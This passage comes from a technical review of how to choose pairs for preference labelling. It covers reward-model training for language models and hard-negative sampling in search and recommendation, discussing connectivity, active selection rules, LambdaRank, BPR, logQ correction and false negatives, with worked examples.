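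If no path connects two items, the resistance between them is infinite. If only ten labels join two groups of items, the estimated score difference between an item in one group and an item in the other has a standard error of at least 0.63, however thoroughly raters compare the items within each group. For all scores to be finite, each group must also have won at least one comparison against the other, however one divides the items into two groups. For example, an item that has won all its comparisons gets an infinite score.

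These calculations use the graph Laplacian, a matrix whose diagonal entries are the total conductance at each item and whose off-diagonal entries are minus the conductance between two items. Its pseudo-inverse (an inverse that ignores any constant added to every score) gives all the effective resistances. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and colleagues show that the Laplacian governs the estimation error and derive guidelines for choosing pairs from it. They scale the Laplacian of the plain graph by dividing it by the number of lines in that graph. The last column of the table gives the second-smallest eigenvalue of this scaled version, called the Fiedler value, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, meaning that some items have no chain of comparisons linking them.

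### Connectivity for features and neural networks

By this standard most preference datasets are hopeless, because their graphs consist of isolated pairs, and only shared features let a reward model learn from them. Pukdee and colleagues extend the graph calculation to this case with a quantity that they call connectivity. For a pair distribution P, a distribution Q of the responses that matter in use, and a class of score functions, it is the smallest value, over any two different functions f and g in the class, of

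average over P of (f's gap − g's gap)² / variance of (f − g) over responses drawn from Q

where the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Low connectivity means that the model class contains two score functions that disagree on the responses that matter but predict almost the same gaps on the compared pairs. The labels can barely tell those functions apart.

When each item has its own free score, connectivity equals the Fiedler value up to a constant factor. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. If the features are length and politeness, and the two responses in every compared pair have the same length, the data contain no information about the weight on length. Connectivity is then zero, even if the dataset covers a million prompts. Pukdee and colleagues also computed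 connectivity for two-layer neural networks and for reward models trained on public datasets.

Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity and, for typical model classes, shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If connectivity is halved, keeping the same bound therefore takes four times as many labels. In synthetic tests with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Both very easy and very hard negatives lowered connectivity. They then chose the distribution of losing responses to maximise connectivity, which improved accuracy when the true gaps were large, but not when they were so small that the labels were nearly random.

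Features also affect which pairs are informative. Suppose one feature determines the score, with a weight of 1, and two responses differ by z on that feature. One label then provides z²p(1 − p) of information about the weight, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.0025 at a difference of 0.1, 0.20 at 1 and 0.17 at 5, with a peak of 0.44 at 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. Comparing two near-duplicates therefore provides almost no information about the weight, even though the label is unpredictable. A near-tie between a long, dull answer and a short, witty one is much more useful because it shows how raters weigh length against wit.

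### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that raters should also compare responses to different prompts. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so raters often pick the worse one. Suppose quality within a prompt follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the probability that a rater picks the better response is the logistic function of the gap in quality. Raters then get about 67.5% of random pairs right, compared with 77.8% if the standard deviation is 2. Mixing prompts widens the gaps, because prompts differ in how good their responses are on average. They prove that this raises the expected share of correct labels whenever quality within each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

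A higher share of correct labels doesn't necessarily mean more information, because labels on very lopsided pairs are almost always correct but rarely useful. For a model that scores features, though, wider gaps do carry more information up to about 2.4, so more correct labels do come with more information over the range that matters.

The experiments used six base language models, two Anthropic datasets (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness) and 40,000 simulated labels per run. Sun and colleagues generated the labels from an existing reward model, which they treated as the truth, and added noise. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

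To find the source of the gain, Sun and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which they generated ten responses to each prompt and kept either the two middle-ranked ones or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons were often useless for picking responses, and cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially. With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt comparisons helped less but did no evident harm. The average gap between responses in ordinary random pairs was close to that in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that the problem is common in practice.

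This method might work less well with real raters than in the simulation. A reward model can score any two responses, but a person comparing a recipe with a poem has to judge which is the better example of its kind. The reward model's scores may also not be comparable across prompts if it was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

### Methods for choosing pairs

In **uncertainty sampling**, the developer fits a model to the existing labels, predicts a win probability for every unlabelled pair, sends raters the pairs closest to 50%, and refits the model. *CoAct* (2026) uses several versions proposed by Muldrew and colleagues as baselines. One picks the prompts for which the language model's output is least predictable. Another picks the pairs whose predicted winner is least certain. A hybrid selects prompts by the first method, generates response pairs for them, and keeps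 the least certain pairs.

A prediction of 50% can mean that hundreds of labels have established a tie, or that the training data contained nothing similar. Another label is likely to improve the model much only in the second case. Early work on learning from human preferences tried to identify such cases by training several reward models and querying the pairs on which their predictions disagreed. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), the researchers behind that early work found that this made performance worse on some tasks. Cercola and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty in the last layer of a single reward model from the curvature of its loss. They then pair the response that looks best with a rival chosen partly for its strength and partly for how uncertain the outcome is.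 On a two-dimensional numerical test problem, an equal mix of the two criteria needed the fewest queries.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a rule for separating known ties from unknown ones. The rule scores each pair by taking the half-width of the confidence interval for the gap and subtracting the absolute value of the estimated gap. The score is how much the half-width must shrink before the interval excludes zero, and raters compare the pair with the highest score first. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1, so its order is already settled despite the wide interval. A pair at 0.5 ± 1.5 scores 1, so it goes to the raters before the first pair.

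The paper analyses a case with many unrelated gaps of 1 and one small gap. With 100 gaps, the smallest of them 0.1, a rule that uses only interval widths needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while this one needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage comes from the goal of ordering every pair correctly, and would mostly disappear if the order of the near-tie didn't matter.

**D-optimal design** lets the developer choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. Each pair is represented by z, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and contributes the matrix zzᵀ, ideally multiplied by p(1 − p). The developer chooses how often to sample each pair to maximise the determinant of the summed matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the feature weights. A related criterion, G-optimality, minimises the largest variance of any predicted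 gap. Neither criterion depends on which response in a pair is estimated to be better, or on which responses the trained policy will write.

**Policy-aimed design.** Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to improve the final policy. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Their criterion is

trace(I × Σ⁻¹)

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs and I is the covariance of the features among responses that the best policy would write. An error in some feature weight counts heavily only if that policy's responses vary on the feature. Han and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall under DPO is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove that no other way of training on the same pairs can do better than a smaller constant times the same quantity.

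When each response has its own free score, the criterion is, up to a constant, the average resistance between two responses drawn from the best policy, with every label given the same conductance. The proof absorbs the missing factor of p(1 − p) into its constants, which is reasonable only if the gaps are moderate.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Han and colleagues use the starting policy instead. They generate a pool of responses from it, take the language model's last hidden state as each response's features, and compute the sampling frequencies that minimise the criterion. They then draw pairs and send them to raters.

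**PILAF** (Feng et al., 2025) changes how the policy generates responses in each round of training, whereas the methods above choose from existing responses. Han and colleagues describe its aim as aligning the gradient of the preference loss with the gradient of the true objective, so that each training step on the labels also improves the policy. PILAF needs new labels during training, while Han and colleagues' design works with one batch of labels ordered in advance.

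**Swiss-style tournaments.** In a Swiss chess tournament, players meet opponents with similar running scores. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) applies this to items and updates their ratings with the Elo system after each round. Its variant, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items at random in the first round, then chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the win probability predicted from the current ratings. It drops pairs whose outcome is nearly certain and stops when no informative pairs remain.

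Choosing new pairs based on earlier labels is still label-independent if the new pairs get fresh labels, but it complicates the error bars because standard formulas assume the pairs were fixed in advance. One algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* keeps its guarantee by having raters relabel the entire selected list at the end.

### Do these methods beat random pairs?

In simulations where every item has its own score, choosing pairs carefully can save many comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos gave 100 items normally distributed true values and measured the correlation between estimated and true values for budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Swiss InfoGain stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to achieve a higher correlation. Borda-Copeland, which compares every item with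 every other and counts wins, needed more than 15,000 to beat Swiss InfoGain, but was the best method with larger budgets. The Bradley-Terry model needed about 20,000 comparisons to match Borda-Copeland.

In another experiment in the same paper, Swiss InfoGain reportedly needed only about 550 comparisons to beat a full round-robin of 4,950, whose correlation was about 0.96. This is hard to believe because, by the resistance calculation, 550 labels on 100 items leave a typical score difference with a standard error of at least 0.85, which would limit the correlation to about 0.9 even if every pair were evenly matched. The figure of just under 2,500 is more plausible. The paper's comparison of Swiss and random pairing also changes the scoring method, using Elo ratings for the Swiss pairs and a Bradley-Terry model for the random ones. A Swiss tournament requires many rounds of labelling, while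 a developer can draw up random pairs in advance.

In their first test of the design on language models, Han and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In one task, the design chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, it chose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses for each of 175 prompts. The baselines took the first 175 prompts in the first task and the first two responses to each prompt in the second. Over 30 independent runs of the first task and 80 of the second, the pairs chosen by the design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the starting policy than the baseline pairs did.

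The second experiment used 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Han and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on 80,400 or 96,480 of these pairs, either sampled according to the design or taken from the start of the list. GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy's responses to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses, at three sampling temperatures. Policies trained on the pairs sampled according to the design won more often at every temperature and with both budgets.

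The consistency is encouraging, but a win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the baseline was an arbitrary selection rather than a rival method. Han and colleagues also took their features from a model they had fine-tuned on the winning responses in the same data, so the choice of pairs was not fully independent of the labels. In their simulations, the ordinary practice of drawing pairs in proportion to how often the starting policy generates each response performed poorly and barely improved with more labels, whereas sampling all pairs equally did improve. Rare responses probably appeared in too few comparisons to be evaluated correctly.

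*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. Thirty open-weight language models answered each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. An ensemble of small networks predicted a reward and an uncertainty for each response, and a selection rule used these to choose two responses. A large language model then graded both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues retrained the ensemble after each batch, then used the finished datasets to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

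| Selection rule | Pair chosen | Gain after DPO, average of four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely best responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
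| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst by the judge's grades | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model, the large one always winning | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 on the DPO average or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. By that standard, InfoMax ties with random selection for reward modelling and does worse for DPO. The two rules designed to find the best responses do worse than random selection on both. The rules that favour large gaps do best overall, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by them gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward modelling benefited less, since it took about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match a model trained on the complete original dataset. Random pairs also did well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO,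 but only in large numbers.

DeltaQwen produces the best DPO average but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. When winners and losers come from separate sources, a reward model also learns how typical a response is of the winning source, which may explain part of the failure.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also finds random selection difficult to outperform. It compares random selection, at equal budgets, with a two-stage rule that selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in predicted reward. When the current policy generates the candidates, they may already be varied and relevant enough that a selection rule can add little.

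### Are the informative pairs too noisy?

Melikidze and colleagues attribute their results to noise, arguing that a large gap between two answers gives a clear label, while a comparison between two strong answers gives an ambiguous one. Labels on close pairs can still carry the most information, because p(1 − p) already accounts for the noise that the Bradley-Terry model predicts and is highest at a tie. The noise argument contradicts this only if some further source of error affects close pairs more than lopsided ones.

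Careless labelling instead favours close pairs, because it removes proportionally more information from pairs with large gaps. If raters answer one comparison in five at random, the information per label falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a tie, from 0.105 to 0.045 at a gap of 2, and from 0.007 to 0.0003 at a gap of 5. Upsets, where the weaker response wins, reveal the size of a large gap, but here most of them are mistakes. Raters who cannot tell two responses apart and fall back on length or position would be a greater danger to close pairs. Their labels would teach the model to reward length, and collecting more of them would not help.

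In simulations by Sun and colleagues, raters made exactly the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with no carelessness and no bias towards length. Training on the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt still often failed, and noise beyond those predicted errors can't be the reason. More likely, the two responses differed too little in their features for a label to provide much information about the feature weights. The same explanation fits the weak reward models trained on pairs of strong answers in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, although noise may have contributed there. It also fits the success of close pairs in the Swiss tournaments, where every item had its own score and there were no features to learn.

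A developer training a reward model should therefore be wary of selecting pairs only because the current model scores the two responses equally. It is safer to also require that the responses differ clearly in their features, which the developer can check before paying for any labels.

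## Hard negatives in search and recommendation

Search engines and recommenders often train on hard negatives, the irrelevant items that the current model scores highly. Close pairs often produced poor reward models, but they suit search because users look only at the top of the list, and uniformly drawn pairs mostly involve items further down.

Suppose two queries each have one relevant document among 1,000 others. Ranker X places the relevant documents 1st and 101st, while Ranker Y places each one 40th.

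| Ranker | Errors on all 2,000 pairs | Errors on pairs with the ten highest-scored negatives | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10 of 20 | 0.505 |
| Y | 78 | 20 of 20 | 0.025 |

Suppose rankers X and Y each answer two queries, and each query has one relevant document. X ranks that document first for the first query but below 100 irrelevant documents for the second. Y ranks it below 39 irrelevant documents for both. Uniform pairs count every irrelevant document equally, so Y looks better, with 78 errors to X's 100. If only the ten highest-scored irrelevant documents for each query count, X looks better, with 10 errors to Y's 20. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, also favours X. Most users would too, since someone who reads ten results finds one of the two answers with X and neither with Y.

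A ranker that ordered every pair correctly would do best by any of these counts. Real rankers inevitably make some errors, and the pair distribution influences which ones. Sampling pairs uniformly also wastes computation, because most products drawn at random from a large catalogue soon score so far below the winner that comparing them barely changes the scores.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on the metric

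Burges, Ragno and Le introduced LambdaRank in the 2006 paper *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* to deal with this mismatch. They imagine a ranker that places a query's two relevant documents first and last in a list of 100, producing 98 pairwise errors. Moving the two documents to 2nd and 3rd place leaves only two errors, but the top result is now irrelevant.

A trainer can't simply replace the pairwise loss with a search metric. Such metrics depend only on the order of the documents, and a small change in the scores usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. LambdaRank gets around this by specifying the gradient directly. It sorts the documents by their current scores, then pushes the two documents in each pair apart with a force of

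1/(1 + e^d) × N × (2^g − 2^h) × |1/log(1 + i) − 1/log(1 + j)|

The first factor is RankNet's push, where d is the better document's score minus the other's. The rest is how much NDCG, a ranking metric, would change if the two documents swapped places. NDCG gives a document more credit for a higher relevance grade and less for a position further down the list. The two documents have grades g and h and positions i and j, and N scales the metric so that a perfect order gets 1.

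In X's second query, swapping the relevant document in 101st place with the one in 1st would raise NDCG by 0.85, while swapping it with the one in 100th would raise NDCG by 0.0003. RankNet applies a force between 0.5 and 1 to both pairs because both are in the wrong order. LambdaRank scales each force by the change in NDCG, so its two forces differ by a factor of at least 2,600. Pairs that include a top-ten document make up a tenth of the query's misordered pairs but receive about half of the total weight LambdaRank gives those pairs.

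Burges and colleagues tried ten weighting rules and kept the one that worked best on validation data from a commercial search engine. On 10,000 test queries from that engine, a linear LambdaRank model did about as well as a two-layer RankNet network on the longer result lists. On an intranet search dataset with only 400 queries, LambdaRank's average was higher than RankNet's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

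LambdaRank keeps all the pairs and changes their weights, but software can also build fewer pairs. The *Learning to Rank* documentation for XGBoost, a popular library for decision-tree models, describes two ways to do this. The "mean" method draws a set number of random pairs for each document in a query's list. The "topk" method pairs each document in the current top k with every other document in the list. Both skip pairs with equal labels.

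With k = 10, X's first relevant document is in the top ten, so "topk" compares it with all 1,000 others, and it ranks above every one. X's second relevant document is outside the top ten, so "topk" compares it only with the top ten documents, and it ranks below all of them. Both of Y's relevant documents are also outside the top ten and rank below all ten. X therefore has 10 errors and Y has 20, as before.

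XGBoost 1.7 offered only random pairs, and "topk" has been the default since version 2.0. The documentation recommends "topk" for large datasets, with k slightly above the number of results that matter. For small datasets it recommends "mean", because concentrating on the top can leave too few pairs that change the scores. Mean reciprocal rank, which XGBoost doesn't offer as an objective, would be the extreme case, because only irrelevant documents above the first relevant one would count. X's first query would therefore contribute no pairs.

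### Personalized ranking

Recommenders seldom have relevance grades. They usually have only a record of what each user clicked or bought. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) turns this record into pairs by assuming that users prefer every item they chose to every item they didn't. Its method, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), repeatedly draws a user, an item the user chose and one the user didn't, with every such combination equally likely. It then applies the pairwise logistic loss, plus a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small.

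Rendle and colleagues show that this loss is a smooth substitute for the area under the curve (AUC), the share of chosen–unchosen pairs that the model orders correctly. In the search example, X has an AUC of 95.0% and Y has an AUC of 96.1%.

Later methods kept the pairs but changed how often each one appears. Adaptive oversampling BPR draws an unchosen item more often if the current model ranks it highly for that user. WARP (weighted approximate-rank pairwise), which Weston, Bengio and Usunier described in 2011, draws unchosen items one at a time until it finds a violator, meaning an item that scores above the chosen item or less than one point below it. The number of draws gives a rough estimate of how many violators exist. Among 1,000 unchosen items, there are probably many violators if the first draw finds one, and probably about ten if it takes 100 draws.

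WARP's penalty for a chosen item with k violators is usually 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The penalty is about 2.9 for ten violators (0.29 each) and 7.5 for 1,000 (0.0075 each), so an error near the top is penalized far more heavily than one near the bottom. Leaving aside the one-point margin, the penalties in the search example are 5.2 for X and 8.5 for Y, so X does better under WARP. Training slows as the model improves, because there are fewer violators and each takes longer to find.

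The choice of negatives can matter more than the choice of model. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders*, a 2026 account of a production system for customer support, calls the choice of negatives the "dominant modeling lever" on that problem.

### What hard-negative sampling optimizes

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation*, worked out what a recommender optimizes when it trains on hard negatives. They studied dynamic negative sampling, which draws negatives uniformly from the M unchosen items with the highest current scores. They proved that BPR with this sampler optimizes a partial AUC, which counts only pairs whose unchosen item is in the top share β of the unchosen items, where

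β = M / (number of unchosen items)

In the search example, M = 10 gives β = 0.01. X orders half of the remaining pairs correctly and Y orders none.

The proof treats training as a game against an adversary who reweights the negatives to make the loss as large as possible. The adversary can give each negative at most 1/β times its uniform weight, which is 100 times in the example. Since the loss rises with a negative's score, the adversary does best by giving the highest-scoring 1% of negatives the maximum weight and the rest none, which is the same weighting the sampler uses.

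Shi and colleagues also tested how well partial AUC tracks the metrics that matter in recommendation. They generated 100,000 random rankings of 200 relevant and 800 irrelevant items. Most metrics computed from only the first K results had a correlation above 0.8 with partial AUC at the best β, but below 0.4 with ordinary AUC. The best β was smaller for smaller K.

On three public datasets, two hard-negative samplers beat a method that trains on every negative at once. Hard negatives gave a better model because they changed the objective. Faster convergence can't explain the result, because a method that uses all the data has no sampling noise.

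In the main comparison, dynamic sampling with a tuned M reached an NDCG of 0.181 over the first 50 results on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, compared with 0.139 for adaptive oversampling, 0.125 for WARP and 0.122 for uniform BPR. It also roughly doubled uniform BPR's score on Amazon book ratings, from 0.050 to 0.101. However, Shi and colleagues copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper and tuned only their own methods, so these gaps probably overstate the benefit of dynamic sampling.

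The drawback is that negatives below the cut-off have no weight. With M = 10, a relevant document ranks below all ten sampled negatives whether it is in 11th place or 1,001st, so partial AUC treats the two cases alike. In the second case, no pair trains the model to rank the document above the other 990 negatives. An excluded negative can regain weight only if its score rises into the top ten.

This matters little for a page of ten results but a lot for the first stage of a large recommender, which has to find perhaps 1,000 candidates for a second model to sort. Practical samplers are also less extreme than they sound. One setting that Shi and colleagues tested draws 200 random items and picks a negative from the five that score highest. The negatives therefore come mostly from roughly the top 2.5% of the catalogue, or about 1,000 of Gowalla's 41,000 places.

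### Negatives drawn by popularity

Large recommenders often save computation by reusing other users' chosen items from the same training batch as negatives. Popular items appear in these batches more often, so they serve as losers more often, which changes the training target. Because the winners come from users' choices and the losers come from the sampler, the learned score is the logarithm of the ratio of an item's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The same is true of any pairs whose two members come from separate sources.

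Suppose users choose item A twice as often as item B. With uniform negatives, both items appear equally often as losers, so A's learned score exceeds B's by log 2, or 0.69. If the sampler draws A as a negative five times as often as B, the difference becomes log 2 − log 5, or −0.92. The less popular item now ranks first, and more data would not correct the error.

If the sampler draws negatives exactly in proportion to popularity, A's lead is zero. The scores then no longer reflect popularity, only how much more a particular user wants an item than the average user does. That might suit a service meant to surface obscure music, but it's the wrong target for predicting what people will play next.

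Adding the logarithm of each item's sampling probability back to its score corrects the distortion. In the example, this adds log 5, or 1.61, to A's lead and restores it to 0.69. In practice, trainers subtract log Q from each item's score inside the loss, where Q is the item's probability of being sampled as a negative. Training fits these adjusted scores to the distorted target, so the unadjusted scores are correct, and the recommender uses those.

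Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, found that the standard logQ correction treats the chosen item as if the sampler had drawn it, although every training example includes that item by design. Their version leaves the chosen item out of the sampled items and gives more weight to examples that the model is likely to get wrong. They tested both versions on public datasets, including one from the game store Steam, and on more than 300 billion interactions from a music streaming service.

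| Training | Steam, NDCG over 20 results | Streaming, recall in 10 results | Streaming, recall in 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch negatives, no correction | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.313 |
| Standard correction | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.431 |
| Improved correction | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.462 |
| Uniform negatives | 0.081 | – | – |

Recall is the share of a user's next-day listening that the model retrieved. The streaming model trained on a mixture of in-batch and uniform negatives, so its uncorrected scores were only partly distorted, but the standard correction still raised recall at 1,000 results by more than a third. The improved correction had higher recall than the standard one on the long list but lower recall on the short list.

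On Steam, the corrections recovered most of the loss, but uniform negatives did better than either. On MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, the standard correction raised NDCG only from 0.187 to 0.194. The damage from popular negatives therefore varies widely between datasets.

### False negatives

A false negative is a relevant item that the training data treats as irrelevant. Search datasets contain many because nobody can check every document for every query. For MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, assessors read a few passages that an existing search system had returned and marked the relevant ones. People who train models on the dataset then treat every other passage as irrelevant. Recommenders have the same problem, since a user may never have seen an item they didn't buy.

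Hard-negative sampling draws false negatives, relevant documents that were never marked as relevant, much more often than uniform sampling does. Suppose five of the 1,000 unmarked documents for a query are relevant, and a good model places four of them among its ten highest-scored negatives. Uniform sampling would draw a false negative 0.5% of the time, while sampling from the top ten would draw one 40% of the time. The second rate rises as the model gets better at scoring relevant documents highly.

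These errors also do the most damage at the top of the ranking, where accuracy matters most, because training pushes hardest against the highest-scored negatives and the false ones among them belong at the top. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) notes that the developers of PinSage, Pinterest's recommender, argued similarly that the highest-scored unchosen item is likely to be one the user would want. *SAHC-NS* (2026) adds that picking the hardest item from a pool that is already hard increases the risk.

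Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, measured how common false negatives are in seven retrieval datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to screen the hard negatives and the more accurate GPT-4o to recheck the ones GPT-4o-mini flagged. In their dataset table, 326,301 of MS MARCO's 485,823 training examples (67%) contained at least one false negative, although they give the share as 56% in the text. In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

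Thakur and colleagues then trained search models on versions of the data cleaned in different ways. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, did the same with an open-weight judge, Qwen3-32B. The judge extracts each passage's answer to the query, if there is one, and ranks the answers. They relabel a negative as a positive if its answer ranks above the marked document's, remove it if its answer ranks below, and keep it as a negative if it has no answer. The table shows NDCG over the first ten results for three search models, averaged over 16 test datasets.

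| Treatment of suspected false negatives | E5-base | Qwen2.5-7B | LG-ANNA-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.546 |
| Thakur: discard the whole training example | 0.506 | – | – |
| Thakur: remove them from the negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 | – |
| Thakur: relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 | – |
| Choi: remove weaker answers | – | – | 0.547 |
| Choi: relabel better answers | – | – | 0.551 |
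| Choi: do both | 0.521 | – | 0.554 |

In both studies, relabelling helped more than removal. Both methods stop the model from learning something false, but relabelling also gives it a new example of a relevant document. The gains were small, at about one point out of 100, though on the seven test datasets from unfamiliar domains, Thakur and colleagues raised E5-base's score from 0.425 to 0.445 by relabelling. For comparison, they gained about a point in an earlier experiment by dropping eight of their 15 original training datasets.

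A weak judge can make the data worse. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, E5-base scored 0.501, lower than with no cleaning. Qwen3-8B relabelled or removed an average of seven of every ten hard negatives, compared with fewer than four for Qwen3-32B. Even the larger judge agreed only modestly with human assessors on 500 difficult cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

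Recommender researchers have tried similar repairs. *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026) describes a method in which a language model looks for false negatives among a user's unchosen items and adds them to the positives. Liu (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, changes the loss instead of the data. The correction draws on a standard idea: if a share π of unchosen items are really positives, then

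average loss on true negatives = (average on unchosen items − π × average on positives) / (1 − π)

where both averages treat the items as negatives. Liu's loss also demands a wider margin over items that the model confidently rejects and reduces the penalty on uncertain ones. The second step pulls in the opposite direction to hard-negative sampling, which concentrates on the uncertain items.

Better evidence can also identify which negatives are probably true negatives. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, studied 10,000 customer-support contacts in which a company had offered some of nine products. They looked for simple rules that predict a refusal, such as a low account balance combined with low direct deposits. Each rule had to cover enough customers, add something to simpler rules and apply to the particular product rather than to purchases in general.

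When Rajpal and colleagues checked the rules against held-out purchase records, 94.9% of the negatives the rules picked were true negatives. Training on these negatives instead of random ones raised the area under the precision–recall curve by a relative 12.5%. This approach needs a record of real refusals, which most recommenders don't have.

### When negatives are too easy or too hard

Even with perfect labels, negatives can be too hard. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on their 16 synthetic items by drawing losers with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is an item's true score, and varying α from −16 to 16. A negative α makes low-scoring losers (easy negatives) more likely, zero makes all items equally likely to be losers, and a positive α makes high-scoring losers (hard negatives) more likely. They drew winners in proportion to e^((α + 1)r) to keep the target the same for every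 α.

Connectivity (how well the compared pairs determine the relevant score differences) and accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs were low at both extremes.

A version with three items, scoring 1, 0 and −1, shows why. When losers are drawn uniformly, the bottom item appears in 55% of the pairs of different items. At α = 4 it appears in only 1.5%, because both winners and losers come mostly from the top. At α = −4 the top item appears in 4%. At either value of α, raters would have to label a great many pairs to place the rare item accurately.

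Easy negatives in this experiment differ from those in search, where the winners are fixed and an easy negative produces a lopsided pair. Here the winners change with the losers, so at strongly negative α both items in a pair are usually poor. The result for hard negatives is closer to practice, where both items in a hard pair also score highly. This result is compatible with the success of hard negatives in search, because Pukdee and colleagues tested accuracy over the whole range of items, while search metrics ignore most of that range.

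### What carries over to reward models

Giving extra weight to pairs near the top of the ranking suits a reward model that only has to pick the best of several good responses. A reward model for reinforcement learning also needs the comparisons that a sampler focused on the top leaves out, because the gaps between its scores affect the policy across the whole range of scores.

Results from real preference data suggest that coverage and clear differences in quality both matter. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and computed each dataset's connectivity with respect to the UltraFeedback test pairs.

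| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Learned margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the least accurate models despite their large margins. SHP had the best connectivity but smaller margins than UltraFeedback, and ranked second in accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the synthetic results.

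The popularity correction is harder to apply to reward models. It works for recommenders because they are meant to predict how often users choose each item. In the earlier example, where a strong language model wrote all the winners and a weak one all the losers, adding back the log-probability that the weak model writes a response would leave the log-probability that the strong model writes it. An excellent response that the strong model writes 2% of the time would then score −3.9, lower than the −1.6 for a poor response that it writes 20% of the time. No correction is needed if raters label every pair.

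Labels from raters also change what a hard negative is. In a recommender, the sampled item is assumed to lose, so a false negative always moves the scores in the wrong direction. When raters compare two equally good responses, each wins about half the time, and the effects on their scores cancel. Response quality is also a matter of degree, so a response can win one comparison and lose the next, and there is no fixed pool of negatives to search.

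The search practice of training only on pairs that the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong, as WARP does, is reasonable if the labels are correct but risky if they are noisy. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, and the reward model correctly scores A higher. A rule that discarded every correctly ordered pair would keep only the 27 votes for B. Training on those would lower A's score relative to B's until B ranked higher. The rule would then keep only the 73 votes for A. The scores would end up hovering around a tie and would no longer reflect the raters' preference for A.

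Selecting the pairs with the highest training loss causes the same kind of distortion, because the loss depends on which item won. Developers who want hard pairs should choose them by the model's scores before raters label them, and then keep every label.

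## A/B comparisons between two systems

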